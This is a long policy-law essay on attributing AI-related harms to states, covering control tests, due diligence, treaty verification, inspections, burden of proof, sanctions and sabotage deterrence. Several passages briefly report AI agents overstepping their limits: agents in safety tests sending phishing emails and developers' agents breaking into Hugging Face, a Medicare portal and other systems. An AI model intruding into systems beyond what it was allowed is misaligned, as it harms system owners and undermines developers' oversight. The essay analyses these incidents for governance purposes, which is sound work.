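The AI Security Institute belongs to a British government department, so when agents in its tests sent phishing emails last summer, that was arguably the conduct of the British state. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face was much more serious, but it was not the conduct of the United States. Attributing the emails to Britain would not require proof that it controlled the institute, though Britain may well have breached no obligation to another state.

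Article 5 covers a company's conduct only when the company is using public powers it has received. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it arrests a passenger but not when it sells a ticket. Likewise, the visa contractor acts for the state when it makes visa decisions but not when it trains its next commercial model.

The best-known example of adoption comes from Tehran, where militants seized the American embassy in 1979. Iran was already at fault for failing to protect the embassy. The occupation itself became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities decided to continue it. Ordinary political support doesn't amount to adoption. When the Chinese embassy in Washington called the distillation accusations an attack on China's AI industry, it defended the laboratories without adopting their conduct.

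### How much control is enough

Article 8 is the exception most likely to matter for a private developer, and lawyers have argued for decades about what "control" means in it.

In *Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed. It ruled that the US would be responsible for those abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. Malik and colleagues point out that even selecting targets and planning an operation as a whole did not amount to effective control.

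The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in the 1999 case of Duško Tadić, requiring only "overall control" of an organised armed group. The state had to do more than pay and equip the group. It also had to help plan and supervise the group's military operations, but it did not have to control each one.

Bosnia relied on the overall control test when it argued that Yugoslavia, whose legal successor is Serbia, was responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica. Belgrade had paid the salaries of some Bosnian Serb officers and processed General Ratko Mladić's promotion. The International Court of Justice (2007) ruled that this didn't make the Bosnian Serb army an organ of Yugoslavia. A formally separate group counts as an organ only if it depends completely on the state, and the Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with Belgrade about strategy. The court also rejected the overall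 control test because it stretched the connection between a state and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". It kept the effective control test, which requires that the state gave instructions for, or exercised control over, each operation that broke the law.

Cassese (2007), who had been one of the judges in Tadić's appeal, thought overall control was the better test for organised groups, as he explained in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. Eatwell, in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups*, notes that under effective control a sponsor can escape direct responsibility by keeping its proxies at arm's length. An AI developer could be a convenient proxy, since a government could pay for attacks and leave the details to the developer's agents.

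That is a weakness, but the looser test also has a drawback. Under it, a government that helped plan and supervise a developer's work might be held responsible for operations it knew nothing about, which would give it a reason to supervise less. For now, a state bringing a claim will probably have to prove effective control.

### Four kinds of company

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a private laboratory that gets half its budget from the government secretly performs one. The funding alone would not make the run the state's act under either control test. State ownership of the laboratory would not be enough by itself either. An international tribunal once treated a seizure of property by Iran's state oil company as the company's own act, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure.

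The answer changes if the government's grant was for that particular run and specified its size, because the grant then amounts to an instruction. Investigators should therefore try to get the grant agreement, which is much better evidence than the laboratory's accounts.

For a firm with a military contract, attribution to the state depends on who ran the model and what they had been told to do. If soldiers ran it, Article 4 applies. If the firm's staff used it to attack a network that the defence ministry had chosen, they were acting on the ministry's instructions.

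A harder case is one in which a ministry orders lawful reconnaissance and the firm's agent breaks into a foreign hospital while carrying it out. A state that gives lawful instructions generally isn't responsible if someone carries them out unlawfully, unless the unlawful act was really part of the mission. But if officers had effective control of the operation, the state is responsible even if the agent ignored particular instructions. A ministry that sets a goal and stops watching may therefore be in a better legal position than one that supervises closely, which is a bad incentive when agents sometimes depart from their instructions.

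The contract doesn't make the firm's other work the state's conduct. The choice of test matters more for this firm than for the other three companies, because a ministry that helps plan and supervise a whole programme of cyber operations could have overall control of the programme without effective control of each attack.

The third company is one whose conduct the government only knows about. In September, American agencies judged that Beijing was probably aware of Chinese laboratories' distillation campaigns. Even certain knowledge wouldn't make the campaigns China's own acts, because knowing about conduct is different from instructing, directing or controlling it. The United States would also have to identify an obligation that China had breached. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of intellectual property for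 commercial advantage. But that was a political commitment, not a legally binding one. Knowing about a campaign also falls short of supporting it, and whether distillation is theft is disputed.

The fourth company is one that the government could stop but doesn't. In June, the US government showed that it could get a leading model shut down within hours. But the control tests require a state to have actually exercised control, so unused power doesn't count. If it did, the United States would be responsible for nearly everything its developers do.

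For the third and fourth companies, another country needs a claim about the government's own inaction.

### Due diligence

Under international law, a state has a duty of due diligence to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory. A state that breaches this duty is responsible for its own failure to act, so an injured state can bring a claim without proving that the other state controlled whoever caused the harm.

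#### Knowledge

The classic case on this duty began in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. *Summary of Relevant Aspects of Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (2016), from IILJ, a research institute at New York University, puts the toll at 45 dead and 42 wounded. Britain couldn't show who had laid the mines. It alleged that Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's help, but the ICJ ruled in 1949 that such a serious charge required more certainty than the evidence provided.

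Albania lost anyway, by 11 votes to 5. The court held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The presence of mines didn't prove that Albania knew about them or shift the burden of proof. But Albania's exclusive control of its territory made direct evidence hard for Britain to get, so the court allowed a more generous use of circumstantial evidence. It concluded that Albania must have known, because Albania kept a close watch on the channel and an ordinary lookout on the coast would have seen the minelaying. Albania had also failed to warn the ships, even though a lookout post reported them two hours before the first explosion.

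The same reasoning would only partly support a claim by country A against country B, where Marlow rented its 30,000 chips. B's officials probably knew about the building but may not have known about the training run. A could easily strengthen its case by sending B a formal warning with whatever evidence it has. If B then did nothing and the run later caused serious harm, B could hardly claim it hadn't known.

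#### Capacity and reasonable steps

In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice found that Belgrade had neither carried out the genocide nor been complicit in it, but had breached its duty to prevent it. Complicity required clear awareness that genocide was about to happen or under way, whereas the duty to prevent applied once Belgrade knew, or should normally have known, of a serious danger of genocide.

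How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people involved. The court looked at geographical distance, political and other links, and what the law allowed the state to do. The government in Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government and did nothing. A state can't defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded.

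The court limited its ruling to the Genocide Convention, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy. The analogy fits the fourth company well because a government's power to stop a developer, though irrelevant to whether it controls the developer, counts against the government if it doesn't use that power.

Timing also affects whether the US can plead ignorance. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June 2026, the US could plausibly have said it had no reason to expect this. By the end of August, three American developers had disclosed similar break-ins. If an American developer's agent damages a foreign hospital in 2027, the US will find it much harder to argue that it couldn't have known of the danger. It would then have to show what it had done to prevent such damage, such as requiring developers to isolate their tests. The Medicare breach was probably too minor to support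 a claim.

#### Proving a lack of care

Argentina's case against Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river shows how hard due diligence claims are to win. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its duty to cooperate with Argentina and the river's joint commission while planning the mills, but that authorising the mill that was built had not breached its duty to protect the environment.

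The court found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had failed to act with due diligence. Inter Press Service pointed to a possible reason for such gaps in the evidence. The river already had a lot of phosphorus, but the joint commission's rules set no maximum, so there was no agreed limit to judge the mill against. States likewise haven't agreed on how capable an AI model must be before its host state has to act, or on which safeguards are enough, so a host state can usually argue that whatever it did was reasonable.

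Procedural duties are easier to enforce, and they apply earlier. A state breaches a duty to prevent harm only when the harm occurs, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe. But it can breach a duty to assess a risk or notify its neighbours even if no harm has occurred. In 2015 the ICJ ruled that Costa Rica should have assessed the environmental impact of a road along its border with Nicaragua before building it, even though Nicaragua hadn't proved that the road caused significant harm. The equivalent for AI would be a duty to assess the risks of a very large training run and share the results before the run begins.

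Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. However, lawyers still dispute the principle's status and exact content, and it gives little guidance on which measures a state must take. A government could claim to have followed it by requiring safety reports or by banning frontier training.

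The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change offers firmer support. The court described a stringent standard of due diligence and said that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate private companies' emissions. Advisory opinions aren't binding, and several treaties cover the climate while none covers frontier AI. But the opinion makes it harder to argue that private ownership puts a dangerous industry outside a government's duties.

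### Rich and poor host states

If the duty depends on capacity, the United States has to do more than a small country with one large data centre and no AI specialists. That seems fair, because a government can't use expertise it doesn't have. But it would also make the small country attractive to Marlow, since the worse the country's inspectors are, the less it is required to do. Tran expects unequal national capacities to make cross-border AI harms more frequent and more severe.

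Judges faced the same difficulty with deep-sea mining, where a company needs a state to sponsor it. In *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) held that rich and poor sponsoring states generally have the same obligations. Otherwise, mining companies would set up subsidiaries in poor states to escape strict rules, as shipowners do when they register ships under flags of convenience. The chamber still allowed some precautionary measures to vary with a state's capabilities.

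Equal duties can also be unfair because a poor state might be in breach from the day a data centre opens, or might have to turn away an investment that richer countries compete for.

A reasonable compromise is to excuse poor states from searching their territory for hidden clusters, but to hold every state that agrees to host a large one to the same minimum standard. The host can charge for the inspections. If 30,000 chips are rented continuously at $2 an hour each, they earn about $526 million a year. A 0.5% fee would raise $2.6 million, enough to pay 26 inspectors $100,000 each. The host might struggle to find 26 qualified people, but several small states could share a team.

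### The rule for outer space

Under a due diligence standard, the victim must prove that the host state was careless. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 avoids much of this difficulty by making states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. The "appropriate" state must also authorise private activities and supervise them continuously.

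The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which wanted to let them in.

The Liability Convention of 1972 added a requirement that a launching state pay for damage its space object causes on the ground, even if the state was not negligent. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million under the convention. The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

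Supervision of companies can also work across borders. In 2017, American regulators refused to authorise four satellites from the Californian start-up Swarm Technologies, partly because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them from India anyway in January 2018, and that December it agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty. Marlow did something similar by taking its training run to country B. The United States had good reason to pursue Swarm because it was internationally responsible for what the company put into orbit.

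The law of the sea has a weaker version. NUS Centre for International Law's *Observations on the interface between the Authority and sponsoring States* (2019) quotes a provision that makes states responsible for ensuring that their companies follow the rules on the deep seabed. A sponsoring state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures isn't liable if its company breaks the rules anyway. If the company can't pay, the loss may go uncompensated.

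### An equivalent for AI

An argument for extending the space rule to AI might run as follows:

1. High-risk AI development in one country can seriously harm people in others.
2. The harmed country usually can't prove that the host state controlled the developer or was careless.
3. The host state can authorise and supervise the developer.
4. When one state can supervise a dangerous activity and its victims can't, that state should answer for the harm.
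5. So host states should authorise and supervise high-risk AI development and answer for the harm it causes abroad.

The first premise requires only that serious harm be possible, which is hard to deny after the intrusions of 2026. The second follows from the control tests and from who holds the evidence. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that private firms make many of the most consequential decisions about frontier AI, including what to build and when to release it, while states have only "called on" these firms to respect human rights.

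The third premise holds better for a state's legal power over developers than for its knowledge of what they do. The EU has legal powers over developers but still could not count their incidents. A host state that had to pay for accidents would have a strong reason to supervise developers better, but even a good supervisor would fail to foresee some accidents.

The fourth premise is the most disputable, because the developer understands its models better than any government and takes most of the profit. But a host state that answers to other states can still hold the developer responsible. American law requires space launch companies to carry insurance for damage to third parties, up to $500 million, and AI law could require developers to insure themselves and repay the government. In a catastrophe, the insurance and the developer's assets would not be enough, and taxpayers in the host state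 would bear much of the loss. That is still fairer than leaving it with the victims abroad.

#### Would host states agree?

Washington and Moscow accepted the space rule when private companies had very little in space, so it placed almost no burden on them. A similar rule for AI would make the United States and China responsible for the conduct of some of their most valuable companies while the two countries race each other. Tran also sees geopolitical rivalry as a major obstacle to shared liability rules.

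In return, the United States, for example, could bring a claim if a Chinese laboratory's agents damaged American hospitals, without having to prove what Beijing knew. But each government probably expects to be accused at least as often as it accuses, so neither is likely to accept strict liability soon. The seabed version is more realistic. Each host would have to license and supervise large training runs, and would be liable only if it did so badly. That would also create the agreed standard that Argentina lacked in its case against Uruguay.

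#### Could supervision become control?

A government that must supervise every large training run gains access to the developer's plans and a reason to interfere with them. For example, it might quietly demand a version of a model for its own spies. Close supervision could also bring the government nearer to effective control, although approving a training run is still very different from ordering an unlawful one.

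Like a national AI law, a treaty could limit the grounds for refusing a licence and require written reasons. Those rules wouldn't help a developer much in a country whose courts never rule against the government.

#### Which state answers?

Marlow is based in A, rents chips in B and has a subsidiary in C. Space law partly solves this problem by allowing several countries to be launching states for the same object. The victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and they can divide the cost among themselves. For AI, the states where the controlling company is based and where the chips are located could both be responsible. If B never joined the treaty, A would still be responsible for Marlow, so the company would gain little by moving the training run abroad.

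The approach works less well for a project like Covenant-72B, whose participants can lend chips from anywhere. It would be unreasonable to hold every participant's country liable for the whole model when some participants contributed only a few chips. The coordinator's home state is the natural one to hold liable, but a project could choose a coordinator in a country outside the treaty or try to operate without a coordinator.

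Open-weight models add a difficulty because people in other countries can modify them. The developer's host state could fairly be held responsible for allowing publication, and the state where someone later removed the safeguards could be held responsible for the removal. If the person who removed them is anonymous, that state is unknown, and the victim can seek redress only from the developer's host state.

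## Who makes the finding and what may follow from it

Even if a rule held host states responsible for their developers, someone would still have to decide what had happened. If country A announces that Marlow trained an unlicensed model in country B, B can deny it, and most other governments can't check. Only a few states have satellites, intercepted messages and informants inside foreign companies, so the rest have to decide whether to believe those few.

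| Who makes the finding | Access to evidence | Decision rule | Time taken in a past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Its own intelligence | Its government decides | 25 days (hack of Sony Pictures, 2014) |
| A coalition | Mostly what one or two members share | Each government signs or doesn't | 8 months (NotPetya) |
| A technical inspectorate | Sites that a treaty opens, if the accused state cooperates | Staff report, then members vote on what follows | Almost 5 years (Douma) |
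| A court | What the two sides submit | A majority of judges | 14 years (Srebrenica) |

### Accusations by one state or several

A single state can act quickly because it needs nobody's agreement. It can also keep its evidence secret, which protects its sources but leaves other governments little basis for judging the finding. When American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, China called the accusation "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. A third country had no good way to tell who was right.

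Other governments therefore rely on the accuser's record. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, wrongly told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. In early 2022 American officials correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but several European governments doubted them, partly because of Iraq. A false accusation about a secret training run would probably make governments less likely to believe the next true one.

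States often make joint accusations about cyberattacks, but a joint statement can go only as far as its most cautious signatory will accept. In July 2021 the United States, Britain, the EU and NATO all condemned the hacking of Microsoft's Exchange email servers. The United States and Britain blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, which is an allegation of conduct by a state. The EU said only that the activity came from Chinese territory, which is at most an allegation that China failed to exercise due diligence.

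A long list of signatories can also look like stronger evidence than it is, because ten governments that rely on the same American intercept have one piece of evidence between them. Their signatures still have practical value. After the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Britain shared intelligence with its allies, and more than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian officials. Independent inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed which nerve agent had been used, but had no authority to identify the attackers.

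### What inspectorates have achieved

The Security Council had created a body with that authority in 2015, but only for Syria. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the UN and the OPCW ran together, blamed the Syrian government for four chemical attacks and Islamic State for two. Its mandate needed renewal, so any permanent member of the Council could end it with a veto. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension in October 2017, two days before the mechanism blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more extensions in November, and the mechanism closed.

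In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Its Investigation and Identification Team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on Ltamenah and for the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people. In 2024 the team blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack, which makes it harder to dismiss the team as a tool against the Syrian government.

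Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame, and that the vote had stretched the chemical weapons treaty beyond what its members had accepted. It also criticised the evidence, because Syria would not let the team in and the team relied on samples that other people had collected. That concern is reasonable, but chemists could test the samples by comparing impurities in the sarin with ingredients from the declared stockpile that Syria had surrendered in 2013 and 2014. An AI inspectorate could prepare for such comparisons by having developers deposit model fingerprints and training records before any dispute begins.

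The findings had modest consequences. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, but the Syrian government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects nuclear plants before anyone makes an accusation, to check what states have declared. If inspectors find a problem, a board of 35 countries votes on whether the state has broken its agreement and can refer the case to the Security Council. The board found Iran in breach in September 2005 by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, and the Council imposed sanctions in December 2006. Iranian exiles had revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz more than four years before the sanctions.

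The board voted against Iran again on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Israel had planned the attack for months, so the vote didn't cause it, but the finding helped Israel justify it. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. An inspectorate can't control what governments do with its findings, and it may lose access because of what they do.

### Courts

The International Court of Justice examines evidence from both sides and gives detailed reasons, which makes its findings harder to dismiss as political. But it can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, during the *Nicaragua* case, and China has none. An AI treaty would therefore need its own clause sending disputes to the court, which neither country seems likely to want.

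Judges can issue temporary orders much faster than final judgments. In March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine less than three weeks after Ukraine applied, but Russia ignored the order. Enforcing a judgment is up to the Security Council, where in 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on the United States to comply with the *Nicaragua* ruling.

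### What the AI proposals add

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which one state demands quick access to a suspected site in another. Two proposals are especially useful for deciding who would make a finding. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues design a way for rivals to check each other's computing without revealing secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is a complete draft treaty. The United States and China have meanwhile agreed to a much smaller measure, a channel for reporting incidents.

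| | Members | Access | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues' design | The parties to an agreement | Automated tests on data that the other side can't read | Left to the parties |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | All willing states, with the US and China in charge | Inspectors at monitored sites, and challenge inspections elsewhere | The US and China must agree |
| The US–China channel | The US and China | Whatever each chooses to tell the other | None, because it makes no findings |

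#### A data centre that both sides trust

In Harack and colleagues' design, hardware in a developer's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings, like the hashes described earlier, that can later be used to verify what the code, data and weights were without revealing them. The developer later sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that the two sides build and guard together. Software there checks that the originals match the commitments, runs the other side's tests on them and reports only the results.

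The neutral data centre, which isn't available yet, would remove one of the best excuses for refusing an inspection, the fear that inspectors will steal secrets. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. The monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months.

The design establishes what a declared data centre computed, but not which executive ordered the work. An undeclared data centre would send nothing to test. Someone must also interpret unclear results, and Harack and colleagues let negotiators decide whether to rely on software alone or bring in human judges.

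#### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. They drafted the treaty mentioned earlier that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, and either could refuse.

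Any member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the Executive Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials can search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. A cluster of 30,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 23 hours, so a prohibited run might finish before the inspectors got in. To prevent this, the draft relies on a ban on clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to do the same run.

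The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. In the earlier example, a test flagged 67 of 1,000 data centres, and 18 of those were in breach. Twenty inspections would find about five of the 18 in the first year, and visiting all 67 would take more than three years. That may be enough to deter breaches, but only if the Council approves the inspections.

The Council's decision rule makes that doubtful. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the chemical weapons treaty, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Yet no treaty member is known to have requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, perhaps because an accuser that finds nothing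 is embarrassed and can expect a demand to inspect its own sites.

A veto would hurt China less than Australia. Under the draft, the United States and China would receive everything the treaty's technical body learned, unfiltered, and would also run their own intelligence operations. If the United States blocked an inspection, China would have other evidence and could threaten to leave the treaty. Australia would have no vote and would see sensitive information only if the Council invited it to take part.

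A better rule would let the two powers veto penalties but not inspections or the publication of results. They would still be safe from punishment, which is probably what they care about most, and smaller states would at least get a finding from someone other than a rival intelligence service. Both powers would worry about their secrets, so they are more likely to accept the rule once something like the neutral data centre exists.

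#### The US–China channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and to set up a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The American announcement uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. Neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump also ruled out slowing American development or sharing the American lead.

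The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks in Switzerland in 2024 at which Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. The two countries did agree that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Talk of an emergency channel resumed in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

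The channel could prevent a mistaken attribution. Suppose an American developer's agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital, one of the cases an analyst mentions in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chinese investigators might trace the shutdown to American servers and conclude that the US government was behind it. If US officials had already called to report that a company had lost control of a test, Chinese officials would have some reason to believe them, because a state that planned an attack would be less likely to report it.

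But Washington can report only the incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach after 83 days, and a similar delay would make the channel useless in a crisis.

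### What to do while the evidence is unclear

Under any of these arrangements, investigators will often find something suspicious that they can't explain. Baker and colleagues propose escalating steps for this situation, which would apply to Marlow's compute provider roughly as follows. Suppose country B has joined an agreement, and power meters at the provider's data centre show it using 10% more electricity than the declared work should need.

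Inspectors would first ask B for an explanation. Baker and colleagues recommend doing this through a permanent commission of experts from all sides, like those in arms control. If its members meet regularly, they can ask about electricity as a routine matter, without seeming to accuse B. Scher and colleagues would give B 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it, while the chemical weapons treaty allows ten days.

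If the explanation is unconvincing, inspectors would focus on that data centre. They could check a larger random sample of its chips, interview more of its staff and direct satellites at it. The IAEA's equivalent is to recount all the nuclear material in a plant, which is slow and expensive.

The next step gives up some confidentiality. Ideally, inspectors would learn from routine tests only whether the declared work complied. They could ask for more detailed results, and then for people to examine the code. The developer's own employees would examine it first, since they may already have access to it, and foreign inspectors would read it only as a last resort.

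In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the provider switch off the cluster until they finish. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this is fairly easy at a monitored facility, because an operator can cut the power to all its chips from one place. Inspectors would then know that those chips are idle, but they would learn nothing about hidden ones. If the provider refuses, enforcing the pause also depends on B's government.

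Partial penalties deal with a party that cheats a little at a time. Suppose inspectors find ten separate shortfalls of 3,000 chips, and each is 40% likely to be deliberate. If they penalise only violations that are at least 90% certain, the party can collect 30,000 chips, enough for Marlow's run, without being penalised. If each shortfall brings 40% of the full penalty, the ten together add up to four full penalties.

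An honest party with bad records would be penalized too, so the penalty should be one the inspectorate can reverse, such as a limit on new chips. Inspectors should also judge the ten shortfalls together. If the shortfalls were independent, the chance that all ten were innocent would be only 0.6%, but one careless clerk could have caused them all.

### Moving the burden of proof

#### Refusing an inspection

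A refusal to admit inspectors is much easier to attribute than a training run, because the inspectors know whom they asked and who turned them away. A treaty can therefore treat the refusal as a breach, regardless of what the building contains.

The IAEA used this approach against North Korea. In February 1993 it demanded access to two sites after its own analysis and American satellite images suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in breach without having established how much plutonium it had. The finding didn't stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

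Refusal can also count as evidence of the underlying violation, as a provider's silence can. Suppose the chance of a violation is 20% before the request, and 90% of violators would refuse. If 30% of honest parties would also refuse, to protect trade or military secrets, a refusal raises the chance of a violation to 43%. If a method like the neutral data centre reduced the share of honest parties who refuse to 3%, a refusal would raise the chance to 88%.

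The penalty for refusing must be close to the penalty for the violation, or violators will refuse. Drink-driving laws, for example, suspend the licence of a driver who won't take a breath test.

#### The leaked Anthropic bill

The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, which *Politico* published in October 2026, puts that burden on the government. Officials could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Like California's law, the draft sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

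According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order even after concluding that such a risk existed, and no other agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. Registered evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

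The government would have to prove only that the risk of a catastrophe is imminent, not that the catastrophe will happen. That is still difficult for a kind of harm that hasn't occurred. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths. A developer's lawyers would presumably make the same point to the judge.

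Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed nearly the reverse in 2025. Their bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit them for government testing before release, and to hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If a developer didn't cooperate, it couldn't release the model, and the government wouldn't have to prove the model was dangerous.

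The risk of abuse is a respectable reason for Anthropic's approach. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend development directly. But he also points out that a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse an emergency shutdown power. Anthropic experienced something close to this in June, when a letter from the commerce secretary took its best models offline.

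The draft also protects Anthropic. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz argues that the company seems more afraid of enforcement against itself than worried about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a somewhat different account of the draft's aim from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. He wants Commerce to be able to ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, using an independent evaluator's assessment to support the request.

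Cimino's test would be better than the leaked draft's because evaluators can measure capabilities and test safeguards, but nobody can measure imminence. The burden of proof could also depend on the fact in dispute. A developer should have to prove that it ran a required test, since it holds the records, while the government should have to justify a long shutdown.

### Countermeasures and sanctions

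Once someone has made a finding, or has decided to act without one, the possible responses require different kinds of attribution.

| Response | What the state must attribute | Who can use it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasures | A breach of international law by another state | An injured state with something valuable to withhold | An accuser that is wrong has itself broken the law |
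| Sanctions on a company | The company's conduct | States with large markets or important suppliers | Harm to innocent companies, and trade retaliation |
| Sabotage | The right data centre and what it is computing | A few states with strong cyber or military forces | War |

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty obligation, that an injured state takes to make another state comply with the law. It can't involve force, must be proportionate and must end when the other state complies. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first. It must also show that the other state itself committed a breach, either through conduct attributable to it or through a failure of due diligence. A state that is wrong about the breach is responsible for its own unlawful act, even if it acted in good faith.

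Countermeasures also work badly for weak states. Australia buys less than 2% of American goods exports, so suspending some trade concessions would put little pressure on the United States. Allies could add pressure, but governments disagree about whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures on behalf of an injured one. Estonia has argued that it may, and France that it may not.

Governments can sanction a company without taking the difficult step of attributing its conduct to a state. The EU can freeze the assets of people and organisations involved in cyberattacks if all 27 members agree, and it expressly distinguishes this from blaming a government. The US Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its export blacklist if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company threatens American security or foreign policy, a far lower standard than a criminal court would require.

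A low standard makes errors more likely. In January 2021 the US Defense Department listed the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department's evidence included Xiaomi's investments in AI and 5G networks, which are ordinary for a phone maker. A federal judge blocked the restrictions in March, and the department removed Xiaomi from the list in May. Xiaomi could get the mistake corrected because it could sue in an American court.

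Sanctions have the same limits as other leverage over supplies and markets. They can't stop a training run on chips the developer already has, and they are mostly a tool of the United States, China and the EU.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would disable a rival's AI project if it came close to giving the rival overwhelming power, and that a rival who knew this would not try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already partly exists.

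Hendrycks and colleagues envisage attacks that begin with spying and covert interference in training runs. These could escalate to cyberattacks on power and cooling systems and finally to bombing data centres. They want states to make these steps explicit, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and to build data centres far from cities.

The most dangerous response in the table may depend least on knowing who was responsible. In the earlier example, investigators were 95% sure which data centre had hosted the run but only 65% sure of the whole chain of evidence linking it to Marlow. Sanctions on Marlow would depend on the whole chain, but a state that wanted only to destroy the chips could act on the data centre's location, even if country B's government had known nothing about the run.

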